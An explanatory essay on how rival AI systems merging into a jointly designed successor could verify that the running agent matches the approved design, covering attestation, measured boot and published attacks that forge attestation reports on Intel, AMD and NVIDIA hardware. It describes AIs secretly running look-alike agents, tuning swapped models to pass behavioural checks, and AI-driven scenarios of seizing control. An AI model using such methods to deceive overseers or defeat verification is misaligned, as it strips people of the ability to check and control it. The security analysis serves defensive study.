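# Proving that the AI that runs is the AI that was checked: attestation, compilers and chips

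## The gap between an approved design and a running agent

A value handshake is a proposed agreement between two AI systems whose goals conflict. Both would give way to a single new AI that pursues the goals of each, instead of fighting or dividing up what they would fight over. Most writing on the idea concerns how much weight each side's goals should get. But once they have agreed, each party also has to know that the machine its rival switches on runs the design both approved. Computer security researchers have worked on versions of this problem for decades and have partial answers.

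The usual statement of the idea comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Humans build an AI that aims to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda build one that aims to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two meet. If they fight, the loser may vanish, the winner may end up too weak to hold off a third party, and both must put resources into weapons that they would rather use for paperclips or thumbtacks. A losing superintelligence might even wreck the universe as a strategy. Suppose both AIs agree that the paperclip side would win with a probability of 60%. Each can then rewrite itself as a jointly designed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. If a war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything worth having, fighting gives them expected shares of 0.6(1 − *d*) and 0.4(1 − *d*), while merging gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Alexander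 also prefers the merger to a treaty that splits the territory, because the successor can put each resource to its best use without trade and can respond to outside threats as a single agent.

He attaches a condition almost in passing: the option is open to superintelligences "that trusted each other".

In *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs end an arms race by designing a successor, Consensus-1, and the hardware it runs on. Each country then replaces its old AI under international monitoring. According to an appendix, building an AI that keeps to a treaty should be easy once people know how to align a superintelligence at all, but confirming that both sides really make the replacement "will still be tricky".

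They answer that a gradual replacement needs no goodwill. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its infrastructure already runs Consensus-1, it has to fight that 30% as well as everything its adversary owns. Hiding datacentres is also unlikely to work, because the cheater's own converted machines would hunt them down. But all of this depends on the converted machines actually running Consensus-1. A side that had loaded a look-alike would not have to fight its own machines. By the end of the process it would still control all of them, while its honest rival would have given up control of its own.

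A later scenario, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), illustrates what can happen without a good check. Three AIs agree to split space 50-25-25 and design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the split, but "the primary difficulty is one of hardware". Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips, and the plan calls for new chips that can run nothing else, which take nearly a year to make. In the meantime, the parties rely on measures an inspector can confirm by looking. They shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing capacity and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors.

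Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, calls the cooperation between the American and Chinese AIs implausible, given their unequal power and the friction of negotiating. But if unequal parties did make such a deal, the weaker one would need the check even more, because it would have less to fall back on if the stronger one cheated.

### Reading a program and knowing what runs

Open-source game theory is a mathematical theory of cooperation between programs that read each other's code. It mostly assumes that the code a program reads is the code the other program runs, so it gives little account of how to check this.

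In a podcast interview (Filan 2026, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*), Carnegie Mellon researcher Caspar Oesterheld describes the standard case. Two players each choose between adding 1 to their own payoff (defecting) and adding 3 to the other's (cooperating). Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both get 1 when both could have had 3. Now suppose each player instead submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise, both get 3. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect, leaving them with at most 1.

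That result depends on each program reading the program it actually faces. Suppose one player shows the agreed program but runs another that always defects. The honest player's program finds a perfect match and gives away 3, and the cheat adds 1 for itself, so the cheat gets 4 and the honest player gets 0. The cheat would get only 3 from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium once a player can show one program and run another.

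More sophisticated programs have the same problem. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study an agent called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. They prove that no opponent can exploit it. But they stipulate that every agent has an attribute named "source" containing a valid copy of its code, and DUPOC's proof is about that copy. If the copy is false, DUPOC can find a valid proof about code that its opponent isn't running. Oesterheld is just as brief about real cases, saying that whoever deploys an AI can announce, "This is the source code that I'm deploying."

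In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call the premise that each program receives its opponent's exact program "a strong descriptive assumption". They replace it with partial transparency, where a program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. This models ignorance more realistically but helps less with deceit, because in their model a designer fixes what each program reveals, so a player with something to hide can't choose what to disclose.

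The theorists can reasonably assume transparency because they study what follows from it, but someone else has to supply it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between AI and blockchain technology, points out that a person can receive a valid proof that some code is safe and still have no assurance that the agent they are dealing with runs that code. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, make the same distinction for safety claims in general. Anyone who claims that an AI system has some property is asserting both that an evaluation found the property in some configuration and that the system now in use is that configuration.

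Even if the rivals have examined the successor's design and correctly judged it sound, they still need evidence that the running agent implements that design.

### What lies between the design and the machine

A programmer writes source code, text in a language such as C or Rust that people can read and discuss. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor executes. Before the processor runs the binary, the machine runs its firmware, low-level software stored in the device that initialises the hardware and starts loading everything else. A neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers learned in training, rather than on its source code. There are often many billions of weights, and nobody can read them the way they would read a program.

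Almost every step uses two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short number, typically 256 bits long, that a public formula produces from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same file. A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. Neither tool on its own can show which file a distant machine has loaded.

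The hash of the approved source code cannot be used to predict the hash of the binary compiled from it. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the same source code produces a different binary when the compiler, the supporting libraries or the build environment differ. Two rivals who agree on every line of the source may therefore still have no agreed hash to check for on the machine.

Every check also relies on whatever does the checking. A root of trust is the component at the bottom, which the parties have to trust because nothing beneath it checks it. Often it is a secret key and a little code that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The trusted computing base is everything that must work as intended for a security claim to hold, including the root of trust. For example, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate, the Airlock, that lets an AI agent act only when the agent supplies a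 proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. The parties do not have to trust the agent or each other, but they do have to trust a small proof checker, the Airlock's open software and the descriptions of the world that come with the agent's tools. Publishing the Airlock's software does not show that the gate runs it, so the question of whether the running software is the software that was checked applies to the gate too.

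### The chain and where it can break

Suppose A and B have agreed on a successor, but B wants A to retire while B keeps its own agent, or at least gets a successor that favors B. B can make a substitution at any of seven links between the approved design and the running agent.

1. Approved design: both parties approve a document that weights their goals 60-40 in A's favour. B gives its engineers an earlier draft, under the same title, with the weighting reversed.
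2. Source code and weights: the source code is the agreed one, but B trains the network for one more night on examples of its own choosing and installs the altered weights.
3. Binary: A's inspectors read every line of the source code. B's compiler adds a few instructions that appear nowhere in it.
4. Loaded software: the correct binary sits on the disk, where inspectors find it and confirm its hash. At start-up the firmware loads a different one.
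5. Processor: the correct binary is in memory, on a chip with an altered circuit that gives B control when a particular number passes through it.
6. Link to the party asking: A receives a genuine signed report from a machine that runs the successor. That machine stands in a back room and controls nothing, while B's factories answer to other machines with the old agent on them.
7. Continued operation: everything is in order at noon on the day of the handover. At one o'clock B installs an update.

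B needs only one of these, and can choose whichever A checks worst. The remedies cover different parts of the chain. Remote attestation lets a machine give a distant party signed evidence of what software it has loaded, but it cannot expose a backdoor that a compiler put in the binary. Rivals can also monitor each other while they build the successor, which leaves them less to establish from outside afterwards.

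### How loose the links are in ordinary use

A commercial AI service can easily change while its name stays the same, even when nobody is trying to cheat. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that a public model name refers to a configuration of weights, standing instructions, misuse filters, serving software, hardware and other parts, which providers change on their own schedules. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become oddly agreeable. OpenAI traced the change to a training update and reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

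*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) systematically reviews the public documentation and programming interfaces of nine AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, and seven publish quantitative safety results. None publishes anything that would let an outsider verify that the model answering requests is the one those results describe. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. Because the review covers only public material, a provider may well keep careful internal records of what it serves, but these would do little to reassure a rival who cannot see them.

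Even a good check can go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) gives the example of Google's gemini-3.7-flash. From 8 October 2026, that name no longer returns the model an earlier audit would have checked, and neither the audit nor the model's answers reveal the change.

A party can detect ordinary drift by asking the running system the same questions it once asked the approved one. This test can fail when the substitution is deliberate. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a provider who changes the system and then tunes the new version to answer the verifier's likely questions exactly as the old one did. The verifier may then be unable to tell the two apart, however many questions it asks. A rival with half a universe at stake has a strong reason to do this, so A needs evidence about the machine and how it was made, as well as about the answers it gives.

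## How a machine reports what software it has loaded

Remote attestation is the standard way to get evidence about a machine that someone else controls. As the machine starts up, it hashes each program before running it, and this hash is called the program's measurement. A remote verifier sends the machine a random number. A protected part of the machine signs the measurements together with that number, and the verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If B's machine has loaded the agreed successor, A should see the agreed hashes.

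### Who takes part

The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, divide the work among five main roles:

- The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. Here it is B's machine, which is supposed to run the successor.
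- The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result.
- The relying party acts on that result. Here it is A, which has to decide whether to hand over its factories.
- The endorser vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably. This is usually the chip's manufacturer.
- The reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce. For a successor, the two rivals would have to do this together.

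Ordinary customers rarely act as their own verifier, because the evidence is complicated. A draft standard among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence, and assumes that most will use a specialist. One organisation can also hold several roles. For example, a cloud company may verify its own machines. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that customers of one Google Cloud service could use Intel as an independent verifier instead. Google is then no longer the verifier, but if the machine has an Intel processor, Intel is both endorser and verifier.

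A rival should not delegate like this. Anyone who can change the verifier's reference values can make any machine pass, so A and B each need their own verifier to check the other's machines.

### Measuring each program before it starts

Birkholz and colleagues describe a device with three layers: start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and the core of an operating system. The read-only code hashes the bootloader, records the result and then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, which can do the same for an application. Engineers call this measured boot. Each layer has to record the next one before starting it, because a program that is already running might tamper with its own record.

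Suppose B installs a dishonest operating system that loads B's old agent but records the hash of the successor. The agent's entry is now false, but the firmware has already recorded the dishonest operating system's hash, and the operating system can't erase that entry. A therefore finds an operating system it doesn't recognise. To hide this, B would have to corrupt the firmware as well, and then whatever measured the firmware. This chain ends at code that nothing measures, called the root of trust.

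The machine keeps its record in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. To add a measurement, the hardware writes it after the register's old value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that one number follows the other. The register is zero when the machine starts.

A toy version with two-digit numbers works the same way as the real one. Let H be the remainder after dividing by 97, and suppose the measurements are 27 for the firmware, 64 for the operating system and 58 for the agent.

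1. Firmware: the register holds 00, so the joined number is 0027. The remainder is 27.
2. Operating system: the joined number is 2764, which is 28 × 97 + 48. The register now holds 48.
3. Agent: the joined number is 4858, which is 50 × 97 + 8. The register ends at 08.

A therefore expects 08. If B changes one byte of the agent, the agent's measurement becomes some unrelated number, say 13. The last step then uses 4813, which is 49 × 97 + 60, and the register ends at 60.

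The register's final value also depends on the order of loading. If the machine loads the same agent before the same operating system, the register goes from 27 to 42 (from 2758) and then to 93 (from 4264). A sum of the measurements would be 149 in either order. A needs to know the order because whatever runs first controls how everything else loads. An agent that started before the operating system could disable the restrictions the operating system was supposed to put on it.

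B could easily cheat the toy hash. B could install an altered operating system with measurement 65, which takes the register to 49, and then look for an agent with measurement 55, which brings it back to 08. About one file in a hundred would have that measurement. With a secure 256-bit hash, B would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files.

A can't tell from a single number which component changed, so the machine also sends a log of the individual measurements. A doesn't need to trust the log, because A can check it by applying the update rule to each entry in turn. If the result matches the signed register value, the log is the one that produced that value.

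### The challenge, the signature and the key

B could save a report from a day when its machine ran the right software and send it again later. To prevent this, A sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the machine includes the nonce in what it signs. A then knows the machine signed the report after A chose the number. Birkholz and colleagues point out that this dates only the signature. The measurements may be much older, since a machine can take them at start-up and keep them for months. A signed timestamp can also date a report, but it needs a clock that the operator can't set, and many trusted execution environments (TEEs) don't have one.

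A also has to know that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains how this works on AMD's server processors. Each processor derives its signing key from its firmware's version numbers and a secret that AMD fuses into the chip, so a processor with old, flawed firmware can't be passed off as an updated one. An AMD intermediate key signs a certificate for the processor's key, and AMD's root key signs a certificate for the intermediate key. The WhatsApp app has the root key built in, so it can follow the signatures from the report back to AMD.

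The chain ends with the manufacturer, which both rivals have to trust. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a factory can generate a chip's key outside the chip and copy it in, or let the chip generate its own. If the key is copied in, someone could steal it in the process, and any key used to protect it in transit must also be delivered securely. Researchers have also extracted signing keys from finished chips and used them to forge reports.

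A can also make B's machine pass attestation before it gets access to something valuable. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues list, a manufacturer installs an encrypted machine-learning model on a customer's device and sends the decryption key only after the device passes attestation. To receive such a key safely, the device generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its signed report. The manufacturer encrypts the model's decryption key with that public key, so only the software that produced the report can decrypt it.

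In another of their examples, which is closer to a handover of power, equipment in a power grid or chemical plant could accept commands only from devices that have passed attestation. A's factories could likewise take orders only from a machine that has shown it runs the successor. If B loaded a look-alike, B could run it but couldn't use it to command A's factories. However, B could still keep the real successor running in its back room and relay that machine's genuine report. A also can't take back a key once it has released it, so credentials that expire after a few minutes are safer than a permanent key. The machine has to keep passing attestation to get new ones.

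### What different chips measure and protect

Several technologies are called attestation, and a valid report can mean quite different things depending on which one produced it. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component that holds registers and signing keys. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an enclave, which is a region inside one program. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. They protect it from the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a physical computer. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends that protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of an AI model's arithmetic.

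| Technology | What it measures | What it isolates | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Whatever the start-up software passes to it | Only its own keys and registers | The first start-up code, the TPM, and all software with full control of the machine |
| Intel SGX | The initial code and data of one enclave | The enclave, from the operating system and other programs | The processor, its microcode, Intel's signing software and the code in the enclave |
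| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial contents, plus later components that its own software records | The virtual machine, from the hypervisor and host | The processor, Intel's TDX software and everything inside the virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial memory contents | The virtual machine, from the hypervisor and host | The processor, its security coprocessor and firmware, and everything inside the virtual machine |
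| NVIDIA confidential computing | The GPU's firmware and configuration | Data on the GPU and on its link to the virtual machine | The GPU, NVIDIA's firmware and driver, and the processor hosting the virtual machine |

The TPM gives the weakest protection of the five. Birkholz and colleagues note that it relies on another component to supply its measurements. It also doesn't protect a running program, so B's administrators could alter the successor in memory a second after an accurate measurement. The other four technologies are designed to prevent that. SGX requires trust in the least software, since even the operating system is outside the enclave, but software that serves a large AI model is hard to fit into an enclave. The services that now attest to their AI software mostly protect whole virtual machines, so their trusted computing base includes an operating system.

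AMD's launch measurement covers only what is in memory when the virtual machine starts, so Meta has to link everything loaded later to that measurement. The measurement includes the core of the operating system and a small start-up file system. The start-up file system contains the hash of the main file system, and the main file system contains the software that checks the application and the AI model as they load. A mistake in any of these checks would let the wrong model load even though the launch measurement was correct.

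The virtual machine also has to check its GPU before using it. In Meta's system, the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU, compares it with reference values from NVIDIA, and shuts down if they don't match. None of this identifies the neural network, because the network's weights are data that the software copies to the GPU afterwards.

Meta acknowledges that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt their own memory or the links between GPUs. It is somewhat reassured because the links are so fast and nobody sells equipment for tapping them. That may be reasonable for protecting WhatsApp messages, but a rival AI with its own factories could build the equipment.

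A large model may also run on many machines at once. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which the user's device connects to a front-end server, and the servers check one another before they exchange data. The user has to trust the first server to check the second properly, the second to check the third, and so on. For A, the rules each server uses to accept the next are therefore as much a part of the successor as the code that runs the model.

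Even the same chip can give different evidence in different clouds, so two rivals who agreed only to "use TDX" would leave most of the details of that evidence unsettled. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares the large providers. On Microsoft's Azure, the TDX launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's operating system, and that layer manages the virtual TPM that provides the customer's own start-up measurements. On Google Cloud, the launch measurement covers Google's firmware, but the host also supplies tables that describe the hardware. Those tables can contain small programs that the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to all of its memory, and Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables. A host could therefore interfere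 by putting its code in the tables, without changing the firmware.

### AI services that attest to their users

Apple, Google and Meta already use attestation when serving AI models to the public. Each wants to assure users that it can't read what they send, so it lets outsiders check mainly the software that handles private data.

Apple has gone furthest in publishing what it runs. When it announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, it promised to release the software image of every production build (quoted in Willison 2024). An iPhone sends data only to servers that can attest to running software on a public list. The list is a log that Apple can add to but can't secretly edit, so if Apple made a special version to spy on users, it would have to publish that version before any phone would accept it.

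In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. In those data centres, attestation of components that could leak user data if compromised rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple records all the fleet's Google Cloud hardware in a ledger that it can add to but can't secretly edit, and plans to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live machines. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the two companies built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect it. The protections were to arrive in stages, and InfoQ (2026) described the rollout as a preview that would expand over the summer, with an updated security guide due later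 in the year.

Rivals would most want to copy the use of two vendors. If A trusted one chipmaker and B trusted another, each could require a signature from the chipmaker it trusted. A cheat would then have to defeat both roots of trust, provided that they cover the same software and neither can overrule the other.

At its launch in November 2025, Google's Private AI Compute gave outsiders less to check. Google published hashes of the server binaries in a public ledger, and an outside auditor reviewed the design. But an internal Google service checked the servers' attestation against internal reference values and gave a secret key to those that passed. A user's device recognised a legitimate server partly by whether it held that key. In the IETF's terms, Google ran the attester, the verifier and the reference value provider, so a user who distrusted Google would learn mainly that Google had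 approved its own server. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

Google has since given the service memory that persists between a user's sessions, as Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that the TPU 8tx, Google's first confidential version of its own AI chip, relies on AMD processors as hosts. Even a company that designs its own AI chips and general-purpose processors may therefore depend on another company's root of trust.

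Meta lets eligible researchers examine all the code and binaries in its WhatsApp system, but it keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private. It logs hashes of the private files with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and a phone rejects a server whose files don't match the log. Meta also commissioned a review from the security firm NCC Group (2025), which covered attestation, the choice of models and the instructions. Other outsiders can confirm that a server uses a model Meta has registered, but they can't inspect the model. This may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the server leaks messages. It wouldn't help A, because B would hide a preference for thumbtacks in the weights or instructions.

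Smaller companies are adopting the same approach. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian company Cohere now serves models to business customers this way and plans to release its full serving software as open source, so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report identifies the loaded software but doesn't show whether it is good. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the verifier has to decide what counts as good. B's old agent can produce a valid report containing its own hash. If the approved successor has a flaw, every correct copy has the same flaw and still passes.

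A report also doesn't connect the binary to its source code, so B's compiler could still have added something. For example, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the binary of its Google Cloud firmware and signs the firmware's measurements, so a customer can confirm that a machine runs the firmware Google intended. But Google hasn't published the source code, and it builds the firmware with in-house tools, so an outsider would have to reverse-engineer the binary to learn what it does. Microsoft has published the source code of its layer on Azure, but gives outsiders no way to confirm that the running binary was built from it.

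A report also describes the software only at the moment of measurement, but A cares about what happens later. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Birkholz and colleagues accept that the gap can't be eliminated entirely, because a machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. They aim only for evidence that is recent enough for the relying party's purposes.

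### Checking again

A could respond by requesting attestations repeatedly. Suppose A sends a challenge at 24 random moments each day, and B's machine spends a tenth of its time running something other than the successor. The chance that every challenge in a day misses the substitution is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. Over a week, the chance falls to about one in 50 million. The challenges have to come at random times because B could prepare for a fixed schedule.

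Repeated challenges are much less likely to catch a short substitution. If B needs to run different software for only one minute a day, all 24 challenges will miss it about 98% of the time, and one minute may be long enough for an AI to send orders to every factory it controls. But B has to restart the machine to load the different software and restart it again to restore the successor. A TPM's signed reports include a counter that would reveal these restarts to A, though perhaps only after the AI had sent the orders.

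Repeating the check also helps little if B changes the successor without reloading it. Suppose a flaw in the successor's software lets an attacker write instructions into its memory while it runs. The start-up register still holds the value recorded when the unaltered software was loaded, and the machine will sign that value with a fresh nonce every time A asks. Measuring the code in memory again would catch some of these attacks, but a running program's working data changes constantly, so nobody can publish an approved hash for it.

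Designers therefore also try to limit what can change. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any mechanism for widening staff access to a running server, such as loading additional software. Meta's virtual machines load their application only at start-up, so they have to restart to load another version. Such limits prevent ordinary updates to a running machine, like the one B installs at one o'clock after an honest handover at noon. They don't stop an attacker who finds a flaw in the original software.

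Expiry dates limit how long an approval can be used. Meta's approval of a virtual machine's base software lasts for weeks, and its approval of an AI model lasts for months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after a day. Expiry works only if the machine's clock is correct, since an operator who could turn it back could keep using an expired approval or list. Meta's virtual machines get the time from an authenticated source when they start, then rely on a counter in the AMD processor that the hypervisor can't influence.

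Birkholz and colleagues also describe a hardware watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a machine into a known good state unless it regularly receives fresh evidence that the machine is healthy. The rivals could put one in every machine that runs the successor, so that a machine that stopped passing A's checks would restart without B's cooperation. A machine would still pass those checks if an attack changed only its running memory, so the timer would have to force a restart at intervals even when the checks succeed. Each restart would clear the memory, and the attacker would have to break in again.

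## How attestation reports have been forged

An attestation report is useful to A only if only a genuine processor can sign it, and if that processor signs only what it has measured. Since September 2025, researchers have broken both conditions on server processors from Intel and AMD. Some extracted a signing key, which let them sign any report they wrote. Others altered the stored measurement, so that a genuine processor signed a false one. With either method, B could run its old agent and send A a report containing the successor's hash, A's own nonce and a valid signature.

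### Reading a signing key off the memory wires

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules, small circuit boards that plug in near the processor. An operator can fit a device called an interposer between a module and its socket and record everything that passes, so trusted execution environments (TEEs) encrypt the data before it leaves the processor. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that an attacker could still learn some of what a protected program was doing from the pattern of memory addresses, which were not encrypted. The equipment was thought to cost around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often cited the expense as a reason not to worry.

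The WireTap attack, disclosed on 30 September 2025, cost less than $1,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers needed under 45 minutes to extract a signing key from an Intel SGX server with DDR4, an older type of memory. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. One was a test version of Secret Network, which accepted a forged report and sent them the secret seed from which the network derives its keys.

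Four weeks later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack that works on the newer DDR5 memory and on Intel TDX. They built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated second-hand lab equipment, again for under $1,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system to steer the data they wanted onto the one memory module they were watching.

Both attacks showed that encrypted memory can reveal information to someone who can't decrypt it. Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from the SGX in Intel's PC processors. Intel made the change to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

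An observer can recover a signing key by recognising repeated ciphertext, without decrypting it. To sign a report, the processor uses a secret one-time number and works through it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it looks up an entry in a table that it has just computed. If the groups are four bits long, the table has 16 entries. An observer who has recorded the ciphertext of every entry can recognise each one when the processor fetches it again. If the processor fetches entry 11 and then entry 3, the secret number contains 1011 followed by 0011. Anyone who knows the whole number can calculate the signing key from the finished signature, so the observer needs to watch only one signature.

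The key that Chuang and colleagues extracted from a fully updated processor belongs to a small Intel program that certifies the processor's other attestation keys, for both SGX and TDX. With it, they certified their own keys and signed arbitrary reports on ordinary computers with no protection. One of their forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements but still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

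They also defeated the attestation of graphics processors, which matters more for an AI successor. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language model chat program that passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any trusted execution environment.

One response is to tie the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which each machine puts its NVIDIA report inside its Intel report, so that one signature covers both, and repeats the process about every 72 minutes. This makes it harder to use a GPU report borrowed from another machine, as long as the Intel signature can be trusted. But someone who has extracted the Intel key can put any GPU report inside a forged Intel one.

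Chuang and colleagues extracted the signing keys of a program running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, though not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the encrypted data travelling over the wires between the processor and memory.

Reading secrets like this can be as useful to B as forging a report. If A's factories accept commands from any machine that holds a certain credential, B could start the real successor, let it pass attestation and receive the credential, and then read the credential from its memory. B's old agent could then use it to command the factories. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network in a similar way. They read a key directly from a protected program and used it to get the network's master key, without forging a report.

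Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its product isn't designed to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel has also indicated that it can't repair the encryption engine by updating the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions that it can change after sale, so processors already in use will stay vulnerable.

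Schneier (2025) rejects the companies' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The companies did state the limits in their documentation, but many customers buy the technology because they don't want to trust whoever owns the machine, and A is in the same position.

### Extracting AMD's root secret with software

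In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted an AMD secret without physical access to the machine. Their attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and defeats the mechanism meant to stop a processor with old firmware from being mistaken for an updated one.

That mechanism is a chain of hashes. Each chip has a root secret, and each firmware release has a security version number *v* between 0 and 255. In simplified form:

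S₂₅₅ = root secret, and Sᵥ₋₁ = H(Sᵥ)

Firmware with version *v* gets a signing key derived from Sᵥ, which is the root secret hashed 255 − *v* times. For version 10 the secret is hashed 245 times, and for version 12 it is hashed 243 times. Version 12 can compute version 10's value by hashing its own twice more, but version 10 can't compute version 12's without reversing the hash. An attacker who takes over old firmware can therefore sign only as old firmware, and A can reject those reports.

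Anyone who has the root secret can compute every value in the chain, so only code in the chip's read-only memory should have access to it. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor, the small separate processor that signs AMD's reports. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the secret against reading but not properly against writing. This let them recover the root secret in two ways and forge reports for any firmware version.

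The attack requires full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, and an operator has both. Shen and Qin reported the two stages to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a security brief about the first. To avoid accepting a forged report, A would have to refuse Milan processors altogether. Requiring the latest firmware wouldn't help, because the forged report can appear to come from it.

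### Getting a genuine processor to sign a false measurement

*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes an attack that doesn't involve extracting AMD's signing key. AMD's security processor keeps a table listing the owner and permissions of every block of memory, and the hardware checks this table to keep the hypervisor out of protected virtual machines. The attack targets the moment during start-up when the security processor fills in the table.

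AMD's design relies on the security processor's writes to memory arriving there. But the motherboard's start-up firmware, which the design treats as untrusted, sets some of the rules that route traffic within the chip. AMD locks the rules for ordinary memory but not the rules for attached devices, and the chip follows the device rules when the two conflict. Schlüter and colleagues changed the device rules so that the security processor's writes went elsewhere.

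The security processor continued even though the table was incomplete, so the hypervisor could access memory that the table should have protected. Schlüter and colleagues used this to forge attestation reports. They also switched a running virtual machine into debug mode, which allows the host to read and change its memory. They needed control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, but not physical access.

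*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes an attack that exploits the security processor's privileges. The hypervisor can't change certain control settings on the chip, but it can request routine memory operations from the security processor. The researchers made those operations overwrite the settings, which let them forge attestation on two generations of AMD processors. The attack took at most 25 milliseconds and worked every time.

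A third attack from ETH Zurich, *Mior* (2026), became public in November 2026. It again diverts the security processor's writes during start-up, this time to a device that the attacker controls. The researchers believe the security processor reads its values back to check them, so they used a graphics card, which could return the expected values. They could read and write a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a second test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose signed reports then described the harmless software. B could likewise copy the successor's measurement into a virtual machine that runs its old agent.

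In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues achieved a similar forgery on Intel TDX, using an interposer with $159 worth of parts (*DDRop*, 2026). They made selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor later read old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. The researchers compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, where you can't tell later that a line is missing if someone stopped you from adding it.

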